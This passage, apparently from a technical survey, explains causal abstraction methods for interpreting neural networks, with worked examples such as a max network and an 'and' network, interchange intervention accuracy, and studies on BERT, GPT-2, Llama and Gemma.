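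They also agree that control is not enough for predicting what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If the child uses the general algorithm, we expect them to succeed with arrows too, provided they can tell up from down. An explanation of a network should support the same kind of prediction. To do so, the map must assign new inputs to the right values of the same variables, which a list of answers for old inputs cannot do.

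Tests on new inputs therefore address the part of the objection that concerns overfitting. Sutter and colleagues found that the learned map had low accuracy when the training and test sentences used different names. The choice of test matters, because their perfect scores on random models also came from sentences held out of training, but those sentences did not require the map to handle new names. By contrast, Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how models would behave on altered tasks, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes. A good result on such a test is evidence for an explanation, but it does not prove that only one algorithm fits.

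The theorem's proof does not apply if the map is limited to a rotation, because a rotation cannot make every variable encode the complete state and then assign an arbitrary output to each new combination. The Pythia experiments give some support for preferring linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer non-linear map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model learned the task at around step 3,000. The linear map's fit rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear representations, but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task too.

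A limit on the map also doesn't explain why networks should satisfy it. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear codes. The distance network also needs a non-linear map for D to be a step in its calculation. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the right limits depend on how a system works and learns, and may differ between brains and artificial networks. Sutter and colleagues likewise recommend deciding case by case. A researcher can use a linear map if there are independent reasons to expect a linear code, and otherwise has to weigh each map's accuracy against its complexity.

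## Reducing the network to a smaller causal model

Translating a network into better variables does not shorten its description, since a rotated layer has as many dimensions as the original. To get a model that a person can follow, researchers have to discard detail. The difficulty is keeping the model's predictions about interventions accurate.

### When a smaller model is an abstraction

An alignment links a network to a smaller causal model. As Geiger and colleagues define it, each variable of the smaller model has its own group of network variables, and the groups do not overlap. Any leftover network variables go into a group that corresponds to no variable in the smaller model. A map then converts the values of each variable's group into values of that variable, though it may be undefined for some of the group's values.

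Together, the maps form a function τ that turns a setting of the network's variables into a setting of the smaller model's variables. They also match interventions, because fixing a whole group corresponds to fixing one variable of the smaller model at the converted value. Write L for the network, H for the smaller model, i for an intervention on the network and ω(i) for its match. H is an abstraction of L if

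τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that has a match. An experimenter can intervene on the network, run it and convert the result, or convert the intervention and run the smaller model, and both routes must end at the same setting. A translation satisfies the same equation, but here τ can send many settings of the network to a single setting of the smaller model, so it need not have an inverse. The equation either holds or fails, although researchers who study trained networks usually measure how nearly it holds.

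The equation comes from *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, in which Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) studied when two models with different amounts of detail describe the same system. They worked with random variables and compared probability distributions. They call a model an "exact transformation" of a more detailed one if, for each allowed intervention on the detailed model, converting the resulting distribution by τ gives the same distribution as the matching intervention on the simpler model. Every intervention on the simpler model must match at least one on the detailed model, so that it represents something a person could do to the system. The matching must also preserve order, so if one intervention fixes everything another does and more, its match must fix at least as much as the other's match.

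In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argued that this definition is far too broad, partly because a convenient choice of probabilities can hide real differences between models. For example, if U is a fair coin with values 0 and 1, the mechanisms Y = U and Y = 1 − U give Y the same distribution but disagree on every toss. They also objected that the modeller chooses how to match interventions separately from τ, and a convenient matching can hide differences too. They therefore compared deterministic models case by case and let τ determine which interventions match. Their strictest definition, constructive abstraction, also requires separate groups of variables, and they expected it to be the most useful in practice. Geiger and colleagues adopted it for neural networks with a small change, allowing maps to be partial.

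A voting example from Beckers and Halpern shows why it matters to intervene on whole groups of variables. In a vote on a proposal, 99 people fall into three groups of 33, and the members of each group respond in the same way to two advertisements. The detailed model has 102 variables: the votes, the advertisements and the number of votes in favour. The smaller model has six: the advertisements, each group's total and the winner. Fixing all 33 votes in a group corresponds to fixing that group's total in the smaller model, but fixing one person's vote has no match there because it doesn't determine the total.

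### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

Geiger and colleagues prove that three operations are enough to carry out any alignment. The modeller drops the ungrouped variables, merges each group into a single variable, and then merges some of that variable's values.

| Operation | Effect on parents |
|---|---|
| Dropping a variable | its parents take its place as parents of its children |
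| Merging variables | the new variable has all the outside parents and children of its members |
| Merging values | arrows can disappear, but no new ones appear |

Dropping a variable means substituting its mechanism into the mechanisms that use it. This can remove an arrow if effects cancel. When X1 is always larger than X2, dropping all three hidden units of the max network leaves Z = X1, so X2 is no longer a parent of any variable. Dropping an input is riskier because it fixes the input at its default value. The default of X2 is 1, so without X2 the max network becomes Z = max(X1, 1), which is correct only as long as nobody changes X2.

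Merging variables loses no information, since the new variable's value is the list of its members' values. But it can create a loop, as it did with bubble sort. In an example from *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), merging X1 with X3 but not with X2 leaves no loop-free model that is an abstraction of the original.

If the original model is acyclic, dropping or merging variables doesn't make it wrong about the interventions it still covers, but merging a variable's values can. Two values are safe to merge only if they have the same effect on everything that remains in the model, whatever values the other variables take. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) states this condition for medical treatments, where a researcher may merge two levels of a treatment if every individual would have the same outcome under both.

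Geiger and colleagues give a minimal example in which the condition fails. X is 0 or 1, and Y = X + 2. If a modeller merges both values of X into one, Y can still be 2 or 3, but the smaller model doesn't determine which.

Merging too little can also make an explanation worse. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. "The target was crimson, so the bird pecked" is misleading because it suggests that the bird would not have pecked at scarlet. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" gives a better explanation than one with a value for every shade.

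### Reducing the max network

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the three operations with the max network. They first drop Y3. Since the inputs are positive, Y3 always equals X1 + X2, so both inputs become direct parents of Z. They then merge Y1 and Y2 into a pair, and finally merge the pair's values into a single bit, B.

| Model | Variables | Arrows | Mechanism of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 9 | ½(Y1 + Y2 + Y3) |
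| Without Y3 | 5 | 8 | ½(Y1 + Y2 + X1 + X2) |
| With the pair (Y1, Y2) | 4 | 5 | ½(Y1 + Y2 + X1 + X2) |
| With the bit B | 4 | 5 | B·X1 + (1 − B)·X2 |

In the final model, B is 1 if X1 ≥ X2 and 0 otherwise. The printed formula for converting the pair into B is wrong, because it sets B to 1 whenever Y1 ≥ 0, which is always true of a ReLU unit. It should set B to 1 whenever Y2 = 0. With this correction, the smaller model returns the larger number on every input, and it represents the task as a person might, as finding out which number is larger and then returning it.

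Geiger and colleagues call this model an abstraction of the network, but it fails their own test. We can check this by copying the pair (Y1, Y2) from another input while the base stays at (5, 3):

| Run | Y1 | Y2 | B | Network | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (5, 3) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with the pair from (2, 6) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Base with the pair from (8, 2) | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

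The smaller model is wrong because B records only which input is larger, while the network's output also depends on how much larger it is. Unreachable states do not explain the error. Y3 stays at 8, so the two patched hidden layers are the ones that the inputs (2, 6) and (7, 1) produce, and the network correctly returns 6 and 7. The network adds half the distance between the inputs to their midpoint, so on this base no copied pair can bring its output below 4, yet the smaller model predicts 3 whenever B is 0. The network never selects one of its inputs, even though selecting the larger one would give the same answers.

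The version of the paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* contains the same example with the same slip, and calls the result an abstraction. It does fix a different problem with dropped variables. In the earlier version, an intervention on the network matches one on the smaller model if both leave the same settings of the smaller model possible. Fixing Y3 at 100 leaves every setting of the other variables possible, so it matches making no intervention on the smaller model. But the network's output is then at least 50, while the smaller model still returns the larger input. Taken literally, the earlier definition would forbid dropping any unit that affects the remaining variables. The journal version matches only interventions that fix whole groups and leave the dropped variables alone. As a result, an abstraction gives no prediction for the effect of overwriting a dropped unit.

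A different merging of values does work for the max network, though neither version of the paper gives it. Replace the pair with its sum, and call the new variable Gap:

- Gap = |X1 − X2|
- Z = ½(Gap + X1 + X2)

In the two runs where the bit failed, Gap is 4 and 6, and the smaller model returns 6 and 7, as the network does. The smaller model also matches the network in every other run, because once Y3 is removed, Z depends on Y1 and Y2 only through their sum. Both models return 7 even in the unreachable state Y1 = 2 and Y2 = 4. The values of Gap can't be merged any further, because two different values always give different outputs on the same inputs.

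The two units can safely be added only because they have equal weights into Z. If Y2 had a weight of ⅓ instead of ½, the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) would have the same sum but different effects on Z. Beckers and Halpern warn against this kind of mistake. Total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL, is a real example. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, diet experiments gave conflicting results on whether it raises or lowers heart disease because some diets raised LDL and others raised HDL.

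Rubenstein and colleagues also give a condition under which averages can replace the individual variables in a linear model. Suppose that one layer feeds another, and that interventions fix whole layers. If every variable in the first layer has the same total weight into the second, the first layer's average determines its effect on the second layer's average. For example, if the first layer consists of a and b, and the second computes 3a + b and a + 3b, the weights of a add up to 4, and so do those of b. The second layer's average is therefore always four times the first's.

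A contrived change of variables could still make the bit model fit the max network, at least for whole-number inputs, just as Sutter and colleagues' construction made an odd-or-even algorithm fit.

### A network built to match an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues also hand-built a version of the network that judges whether two pairs of shapes show the same relation. This version reduces to an algorithm with familiar concepts. Each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The algorithm has seven variables: the four shapes, whether the first pair matches, whether the second pair matches, and whether those two results are equal.

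The paper describes the network as having 8 inputs, 24 intermediate units and 2 outputs, although its weights and diagrams define only two hidden layers of 8 units, or 16 in all. Two input units encode each shape. In the first hidden layer, four units compare the codes of the first pair, and their values add up to a distance p, which is 0 only if the shapes match. The other four units do the same for the second pair and give a distance q. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and its remaining four units are always 0. One output unit then computes

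|p − q| − (1 − ε)(p + q)

where ε is a small positive number, and the other output is always 0.

| First pair | Second pair | Formula gives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0 | true |
| differ | match | εp, above 0 | false |
| match | differ | εq, above 0 | false |
| differ | differ | below 0 | true |

The last row requires ε to be below about 0.89 for the shape codes in the paper. The table also shows another slip in the paper, which assigns this formula to the output for "true" even though the formula is positive exactly when the answer is "false". The network answers correctly if the two output labels are swapped and a tie counts as "true".

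The alignment pairs the algorithm's variables with these groups:

| Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|
| each shape | its two input units |
| whether the first pair matches | the first four units of the first hidden layer |
| whether the second pair matches | the other four units of that layer |
| the answer | both output units |
| nothing | the second hidden layer |

The researcher has to choose the groups and the maps for the inputs and the answer, but the maps for the hidden groups follow from a rule. The researcher runs the network and the algorithm on the same input and pairs each hidden group's value with the value of its variable in the algorithm. If two inputs give a group the same value but require different values of the variable, no consistent map exists and the alignment fails. In the max network, for example, Y3 cannot stand for the larger input, because it is 8 on both (5, 3) and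 (2, 6).

Each of the four places can hold one of three shapes, so there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Copying one hidden group requires a base and a source, which gives 81² = 6,561 combinations. Copying both groups from separate sources requires a base and two sources, which gives 81³ = 531,441. Geiger and colleagues checked by computer that the network and the algorithm agree in all of these cases.

This is because each pair's units depend only on that pair of shapes. Suppose the base is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle). The correct answer is "false" for both. Copying the values of the second pair's units from the source into the base gives the same hidden layer as the ordinary input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle), for which the answer is "true". The algorithm also returns "true", because both of its intermediate variables now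 indicate a match. Every other interchange intervention likewise reproduces the hidden layer of some ordinary input. A network with this wiring that answers all 81 inputs correctly must therefore pass all the other tests.

The alignment can safely merge all positive distances into "differ", even though different distances produce different logits, because it also merges the logits into "true" and "false". This reason did not apply to the max network. If the algorithm had to predict the logits themselves, the reduction would fail, since εp depends on the size of p. How much detail a modeller can discard inside a network therefore depends on how precisely the smaller model has to predict the network's output.

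### Two inputs that are always equal

A reduction can pass every test without showing which input affects the output. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* relies on such a case, in which two inputs, X1 and X2, are always equal. The original model copies X1 to X3 and then X3 to the output X5. The smaller model is a chain, In → Mid → Out. Mid stands for X3 and Out for X5, but In takes its value from X2, which has no effect on the output.

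The result depends on how the alignment treats the inputs. Suppose In's group contains only X2 and the modeller drops X1. Setting X2 to 1 then leaves X1 at its default value, say 0. The original model returns 0 and the smaller one returns 1, so the reduction fails. The version in the post passes because it puts both inputs into one group, whose only permitted values are (0, 0) and (1, 1). On these values, "take the first input" and "take the second input" are the same map. The alignment therefore does not attribute the output to X2 specifically, and only appears to because of the name the modeller gives to In.

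One commenter replied that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs. For any smaller model that passes on a finite set of inputs, one can build another detailed model that behaves identically on that set but does not match the smaller model on one further input. For example, adding a unit ReLU(X1 − 100) to the max network and feeding its value into the output changes nothing for inputs up to 100, but the network then returns 102 instead of 101 for (101, 1).

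The author agreed and suggested that researchers should think harder about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable, but distinguished this problem from the puzzle. The puzzle concerns how good an explanation is even on the permitted inputs. A single run on (1, 0) settles it. But no finite number of runs can rule out an exception on an untried input, so a researcher has to examine the mechanisms to do that.

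### Matching each mechanism

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* describes abstraction using category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. It builds on *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024), which represents a model as a diagram, with wires for variables and boxes for the processes that connect them. The same diagram can describe ordinary functions, random processes or quantum processes. Tull and colleagues point out that drawing a neural network this way does not explain it, because its neurons may have no meaning until someone interprets them.

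The 2026 paper treats an abstraction as a match between queries, which are questions that one can put to a model. Let Q_L be a query to the network and Q_H the matching query to the smaller model. With τ_in to convert what goes into the query and τ_out to convert the answer, the requirement is

τ_out ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ_in

where ∘ means that the operation on the right comes first. Several earlier definitions, including exact transformation and constructive abstraction, are special cases. The paper also extends the definition to quantum circuits, so that a classical causal model could serve as an explanation of one.

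This framework distinguishes two directions of matching between the network and the smaller model. Researchers usually start from a particular intervention on the network, such as setting (Y1, Y2) to (0, 4), and look for its match in the smaller model. In the reduced max network, that match is setting Gap to 4, which also matches many other interventions on the network, including setting (Y1, Y2) to (4, 0) or (1, 3). It is simpler to start from the smaller model and leave the values open. The query "what is the output if someone sets Gap?" then corresponds to "what is the output if someone sets Y1 and Y2?" The paper argues that this downward direction, from the smaller model to the network, is more fundamental for many common kinds of abstraction.

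It also introduces a stricter requirement, mechanism-level abstraction, that each mechanism of the smaller model correspond to its own arrangement of mechanisms in the network. The reduction to Gap meets this requirement because the mechanisms of Y1 and Y2 together implement the mechanism of Gap, and the mechanisms of Y3 and the original output implement the mechanism of the new output.

The requirement matters when the queries concern only the output. Suppose the max network contains the useless unit Y4 = ReLU(X1 − 2·X2), and a modeller adds a variable V = X1·X2 to the smaller model and pairs it with Y4. Neither Y4 nor V affects the output, so the smaller model predicts the output correctly even when someone sets V. But on the input (5, 1), Y4 is 3 and V is 5, so checking V's own mechanism reveals the error. Geiger and colleagues' definition would also reveal it, because it compares all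 the variables.

The paper proves which groupings of variables turn a constructive abstraction into a mechanism-level one, but does not establish how often typical abstractions qualify. Even this stricter requirement does not solve the puzzle of the equal inputs, because a mechanism that copies X1 returns the same values as one that copies X2 as long as X1 and X2 never differ.

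## Measuring the fit in trained networks

Trained networks rarely meet the definition of an abstraction exactly, so researchers usually measure the fit by interchange intervention accuracy. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues define this score for one intermediate variable V of the smaller model at a time, after dropping the others. With n possible inputs,

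accuracy = (number of pairs (b, s) on which the two answers agree) / n²

Both models run on the base b, with V (or, in the network, the units aligned with it) fixed at its value from the source s. A function κ turns the network's output into an answer, for example by choosing the class with the highest probability. When there are too many pairs to test them all, researchers test a random sample.

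### A network that is always right and still fails

The "and" network described earlier gives the correct output for all four inputs. Its hidden units are U1 = 0.45A + 0.05B and U2 = 0.05A + 0.5B, and it returns "true" if U1 + U2 − 1 is above zero.

| A | B | U1 | U2 | U1 + U2 − 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.5 | false |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.45 | false |
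| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |

The smaller model has a variable P that copies A and a variable Q that copies B, and it returns "true" if both are 1. The alignment pairs P with U1 and Q with U2. Copying the first variable from the source (1, 0) into the run on the base (0, 1) produces the failing combination described earlier. P and Q are then both 1, so the smaller model returns "true", but the network's total is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so it returns "false".

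Four bases, four sources and two variables give 32 interventions, and six of them fail:

| Copied unit | Base | Source | U1 + U2 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | −0.05 |
| U1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| U1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| U2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −0.05 |
| U2 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| U2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The score is therefore 26/32, or 81.25 per cent. In all six cases the smaller model answers "true" and the network answers "false".

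That score sounds respectable until one compares it with a program that ignores its input and always answers "false". The smaller model answers "true" in only eight of the 32 cases, so this program scores 75 per cent. The comparison gets worse for the network if we leave out the easier interventions:

| Interventions counted | Network | Always "false" |
|---|---|---|
| all 32 | 26 (81%) | 24 (75%) |
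| the 24 in which base and source differ | 18 (75%) | 18 (75%) |
| the 8 that should change the answer | 4 (50%) | 4 (50%) |
| the 4 that should turn "false" into "true" | 0 | 0 |

The network beats the constant program only when base and source are both (1, 1), where copying a value changes nothing.

But the score also understates this network's fit, because four of the six failures are exact ties. Changing the bias from −1 to −0.99 would break the ties and raise the score to 30/32, or about 94 per cent. A bias of −0.9 would raise it to 100 per cent. Neither change would affect the answer to any ordinary input or the values of the two units. The score thus depends on both the network's threshold and what its units represent, and comparing final answers cannot separate the two.

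### Choices that move the score

In large networks too, a score means little unless it is compared with the score a useless alignment would get on the same pairs of inputs. This baseline depends on which pairs the researcher selects. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* calls a pair "impactful" if the intervention changes the smaller model's answer. On the remaining pairs, a swap that has no effect on the network still passes, provided that the network answers the base input correctly.

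*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looks for the carry digit in two versions of a language model that add four-digit numbers. It uses only pairs of problems that differ in the carry into the tens or hundreds column, where swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. A swap that does nothing therefore scores zero. The study used a variant of distributed alignment search that also learns how many dimensions the variable occupies. On new problems, the swap produced the exact predicted answer 1.6 per cent of the time in one version and 12.5 per cent in the other. The models may still have a carry variable in a place or form that the search did not cover, but the low scores show that this alignment failed. A test with many pairs whose answers should stay the same could have hidden that failure.

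A variable matched to a large part of the network can pass the test just because the swap transfers nearly everything, as happened with the complete sum in GPT-2 small. Flexible maps also need a control, since some scored perfectly on networks with random weights.

Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that the score depends only on the answer the smaller model gives under an intervention, not on that model's variables, mechanisms or arrows. They therefore do without the algorithm. Instead, the researcher lists the possible answers to each question and states a rule for how a swap should affect them.

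In an example from Muratore and Mathis, a question about the colour of coconuts has four options labelled X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The source is another question whose fourth option is correct. If a group of dimensions holds the position of the correct option, copying its values from the source should make the model answer A instead of C. Muratore and Mathis train the group of dimensions to produce this result, taking the expected position from the model's own answers. On a standard benchmark, their method does about as well as ordinary alignment search with the same amount of data and training.

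This makes it easier to locate a variable, but it also means the score can confirm little about the algorithm. A perfect score for "position of the right option" is compatible with any method of finding that position. Because the score compares only outputs, a useless variable paired with a useless unit, like V and Y4 in the max network, would also score 100 per cent.

### An early test on language inference

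In 2021, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* applied these ideas to networks that judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Its sentence pairs come from templates with quantifiers, negation and modifiers. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The rules that generate the right labels form a tree. They first compare matching words in the two sentences, then combine the results into relations between phrases and finally between the whole sentences.

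BERT labelled 88 per cent of the test pairs correctly, and an LSTM 46 per cent. The study tested whether BERT did better because it had learned part of the tree. For each of 13 relations in the tree, it built a smaller model with that relation as the only intermediate variable and tried to match that variable to dozens of places in the network. Each trial used 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly and swapped values between every two in both directions, for a million ordered pairs.

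For its main result, the study used a graph rather than an accuracy score. The graph had a point for each example and a line between two examples if both swaps succeeded. The study then looked for the largest set of examples in which every two were connected and at least one swap changed the answer. The smaller model's predictions hold without exception on such a set.

For the relation between the objects' noun phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread", the largest set contained 383 examples in BERT and seven in the LSTM. The best place in BERT was in the fourth layer, above the first sentence's object adjective. The other 12 relations gave sets of 55 to 214 examples in BERT and at most 25 in the LSTM.

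BERT had therefore realised parts of the tree for parts of the data, while the LSTM showed almost no sign of it. The evidence for the exact variable is weaker, because a rival model whose variable also depended on the first sentence's subject noun reached 372 examples, barely fewer than the original model's 383. The measure is also lenient in requiring only one answer-changing swap in a set of hundreds of examples. But it is very strict in another way, because one failed swap keeps two examples out of the same set even if each agrees with all the others.

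### Training a network to fit a causal model

If a network does not fit a chosen causal model, researchers can change the network. Geiger and colleagues do this with interchange intervention training. They make matching swaps in both models, then adjust the network's weights to make the causal model's answer more probable. Distributed alignment search, by contrast, does not change the network's weights.

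One update is enough for the "and" network. It uses the failing swap worked out above, in which U1 is 0.45, U2 is 0.5 and the right answer is "true":

| Parameter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A → U1 | 0.45 | 0.5012 |
| B → U1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A → U2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B → U2 | 0.5 | 0.5512 |
| U1 → output | 1 | 1.0231 |
| U2 → output | 1 | 1.0256 |
| bias | −1 | −0.9488 |

We can reconstruct these numbers with the usual logistic function, which turns the total of −0.05 into a probability of 0.4875 for "true", 0.5125 short of the target of 1. A step of one tenth of this error adds about 0.0512 to the bias, 0.0512 × 0.45 to the weight from U1 to the output, and 0.0512 × 0.5 to the weight from U2 to the output. The weights from B to U1 and from A to U2 stay the same because they multiplied zeros. U1 came from the source, where B is 0, and U2 came from the base, where A is 0.

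Repeating the swap now gives

1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 − 0.9488 ≈ 0.13

so the network answers "true". The other 31 interventions succeed too, and the smaller model has become an abstraction of the network. The training loss is still above zero, since it measures how probable the right answers are and not only whether they come first. A loss of zero would guarantee an abstraction, but an abstraction does not require it.

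A larger experiment used images with four handwritten digits in a grid. The top left digit determines which of the others is the answer: 0 to 3 for the top right, 4 to 6 for the bottom left, and 7 to 9 for the bottom right. The causal model identifies the four digits and then selects the answer. Geiger and colleagues aligned each digit with a quarter of an early layer in an image network. The training images left out certain digits in certain positions. For instance, the top right digit was never 1, 2 or 3. Geiger and colleagues then tested the network on new images with the missing cases.

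| Training | Right answers on new images | Interchange accuracy on training images | Interchange accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| with swaps between matching places only | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| with swaps between any two places | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| with extra images made by swapping quarters | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |

The Stanford AI Lab recommends the score as a stricter check than ordinary accuracy, particularly for models that will be used on unfamiliar inputs. This table shows that the check has to include such inputs, because a network with 99.5 per cent on the training images got almost every new image wrong. The table also suggests why training with swaps between different places worked so well. Copying a 2 from the bottom left to the top right gives the network a case missing from the training images. Swapping pieces of the images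 themselves does the same and worked nearly as well.

A network's answers can also become more accurate without any improvement in the fit. When Geiger and colleagues returned to BERT and language inference, extra training examples built by swapping phrases made the answers nearly perfect, but interchange accuracy stayed very low. Training with internal swaps brought both close to 100 per cent if the aligned variable was in layer 6 or later. Even with this training, a network that followed written commands in a grid world produced the right sequence of actions only 10 per cent of the time when it needed longer sequences than it had seen. The figure was 26 per cent when the researchers also trained it to predict intermediate values.

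### Telling two algorithms apart in Llama

Researchers studying a trained language model cannot choose its algorithm, and several algorithms may be consistent with a perfect interchange accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, combines a month and a number in the MLP of layer 18. Immediately after that MLP, Feucht and colleagues found a subspace for the answer month with an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent. But when asked for the month six months after August, the model could have moved around the calendar to February, or added 8 and 6 to get 14 and later converted that to a month. Under either algorithm, copying the subspace's contents into another month question should produce "February".

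To decide between the modular account and ordinary addition, the researchers copied values between different tasks. When they copied from "what is six months after August?" into an ordinary addition problem, Llama tended to answer 14 (8 + 6), which the modular account gave no reason to expect. Across all such copies, Llama gave the predicted sum more than 60 per cent of the time and never gave a month. This count includes answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114, for which the researchers have only a tentative explanation. Copying in the other direction, from "6 + 8 =" into a month question, tended to produce "February". The 60 per cent result is better evidence for ordinary addition than the 100 per cent result, because the modular account does not predict it.

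The copies also showed where some of Llama's mistakes occurred. For month questions that it answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the copied value still produced the right sum in 63 per cent of the interventions. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

Disabling the 28 addition units lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while disabling all the other units in the same MLP lowered it only to 86 per cent. The study covers one model and only questions that require counting forwards, and it does not show how Llama converts the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues chose the size of each subspace by its score on the test pairs, which slightly inflates the reported scores.

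### Where the failures lie

Most scores are well below 100 per cent. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a success rate of 70 per cent means that an explanation is mostly right. A small logic task shows that such an explanation could still be completely misleading.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to compute (P and Q) or R, where each letter stands for whether two tokens in the prompt are equal or different. They aligned the final answer with an early place in the network and got a score of about 78 per cent. To work out what the score would be if that place held only R, suppose that P, Q and R are independent and each is true half the time.

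- If R is true in the source, copying it makes the answer true, as predicted. This covers half of all pairs.
- If R is false in the source, the network's answer depends on "P and Q" in the base, while the predicted answer depends on "P and Q" in the source. They agree with probability (¼)² + (¾)² = 0.625.

The expected score for a place that does not hold the final answer is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81 per cent.

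Failed swaps can show what the smaller model is missing because they are not spread evenly. Li and colleagues drew the same kind of graph as the 2021 study and searched it for dense groups, in which at least 98 per cent of the possible lines are present. In the logic task, one group contained the inputs for which "P and Q" is false, and the other contained those for which it is true. Swaps within either group nearly always succeeded, while swaps between the groups often failed, which suggested that "P and Q" was a missing variable. The researchers added it to the smaller model, repeated the procedure and found P and Q separately, so they recovered the whole formula starting from only the final answer.

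They then tested a published explanation of how Gemma-2-2B finds a name in a list. The prompt has ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and a question, such as "Who filled a cup?". According to the explanation, the model stores the position of the relevant statement and uses it to look up the name. Only 24 per cent of the possible pairs succeeded in both directions. Almost all of the inputs in the good group asked about the first three statements or the last one, and the explanation failed for those in the middle. A simple rule that kept only these four positions scored 90 per cent on new inputs. Choosing inputs with a classifier that used the model's internal features raised the score to 98 per cent.

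A high score within a group can also provide almost no evidence of fit. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues examined a subspace meant to represent the language spoken in a city. The overall score was 14.3 per cent, but it was about 98 per cent within groups of mostly English-speaking or mostly Spanish-speaking cities. When both cities in a pair have the same language, the swap should not change the answer, so a subspace with no effect would also score well. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general.

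Pîslar and colleagues use the pattern of successes to build a combined model. They assign each input to whichever of several smaller models fits it, and assign the remaining inputs to the trivial model, which doesn't specify any intermediate steps. The "strength" of the explanation is the share of inputs assigned to the smaller models. The combined model suits a network that has finished a step of its calculation on some inputs but not on others, as GPT-2 small seemed to do in its middle layers when it added three numbers.

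They also trained GPT-2 small to evaluate logical expressions with two variables, which gives 64 possible inputs. When they required perfect agreement, each single model in the comparisons they describe covered at most half of the inputs, while two combined models covered 75 and 88 per cent. When they required only 80 per cent agreement, each single model covered all the inputs, so they could not use that threshold to distinguish between models that placed different quantities in the same layer.

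Part of the improvement comes from the method itself, which assigns inputs to models after seeing which swaps succeed and then scores only swaps within each group. The method does not explain why an input belongs to its group. Li and colleagues address this weakness with classifiers that predict the group of inputs that were not used to form the groups.

### What a score of 90 per cent licenses

Suppose that a researcher draws 1,000 pairs at random and 900 swaps succeed. Asiaee uses a standard bound to say how far this sample could be from the score over all pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no larger than

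√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of pairs. For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the error is at most 4.3 percentage points, so the true score is between about 86 and 94 per cent. Reducing the error to one point would take about 18,400 pairs.

The bound assumes that the researcher fixed n in advance and drew the pairs independently. A million pairs made from the same 1,000 sentences do not count as a million independent draws. Someone who watches the results and stops when they look good needs a different bound, which Asiaee provides. One version accounts for how much the results vary and can require far fewer interventions. For a reduced network that classifies digits, it took 93 interventions to establish a score above 90 per cent, whereas a simpler version took 1,219.

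Searching many parts of a network and reporting the best one also inflates the score. A cautious correction divides δ by the number of places searched. With 100 places and 1,000 pairs for each, the margin grows from 4.3 to 6.4 points. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, avoid the problem by using separate pairs to find candidate places, choose between them, and report the final score. Their method compares the effect of each high-level variable on the output with the effects of candidate groups of units. Guiding distributed alignment search with this method took about a twentieth of the time of a full search and gave similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2B. They say that a high score supports a match only on the pairs tested and does not establish an abstraction.

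With these precautions, a score of 90 per cent means we can expect about nine in ten further swaps of the same kind to have the result the smaller model predicts. It does not mean that the smaller model describes nine tenths of the computation, or that it is 90 per cent reliable for any particular input, since the failures may all involve the middle of a list. We also cannot use the score to choose between explanations that make the same predictions for every sampled input, such as two explanations that differ only in which of two always-equal inputs they use. Asiaee similarly distinguishes estimating a score accurately from knowing that it measures the right causal structure.

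The measured fit can depend heavily on how many units an intervention changes. The reduced digit network, which kept 256 hidden units, scored 98 per cent when each unit had a one in ten chance of being swapped, so that about 26 changed at once. With the networks unchanged, it scored 56 per cent when each unit had an even chance of being swapped and about 128 changed at once.

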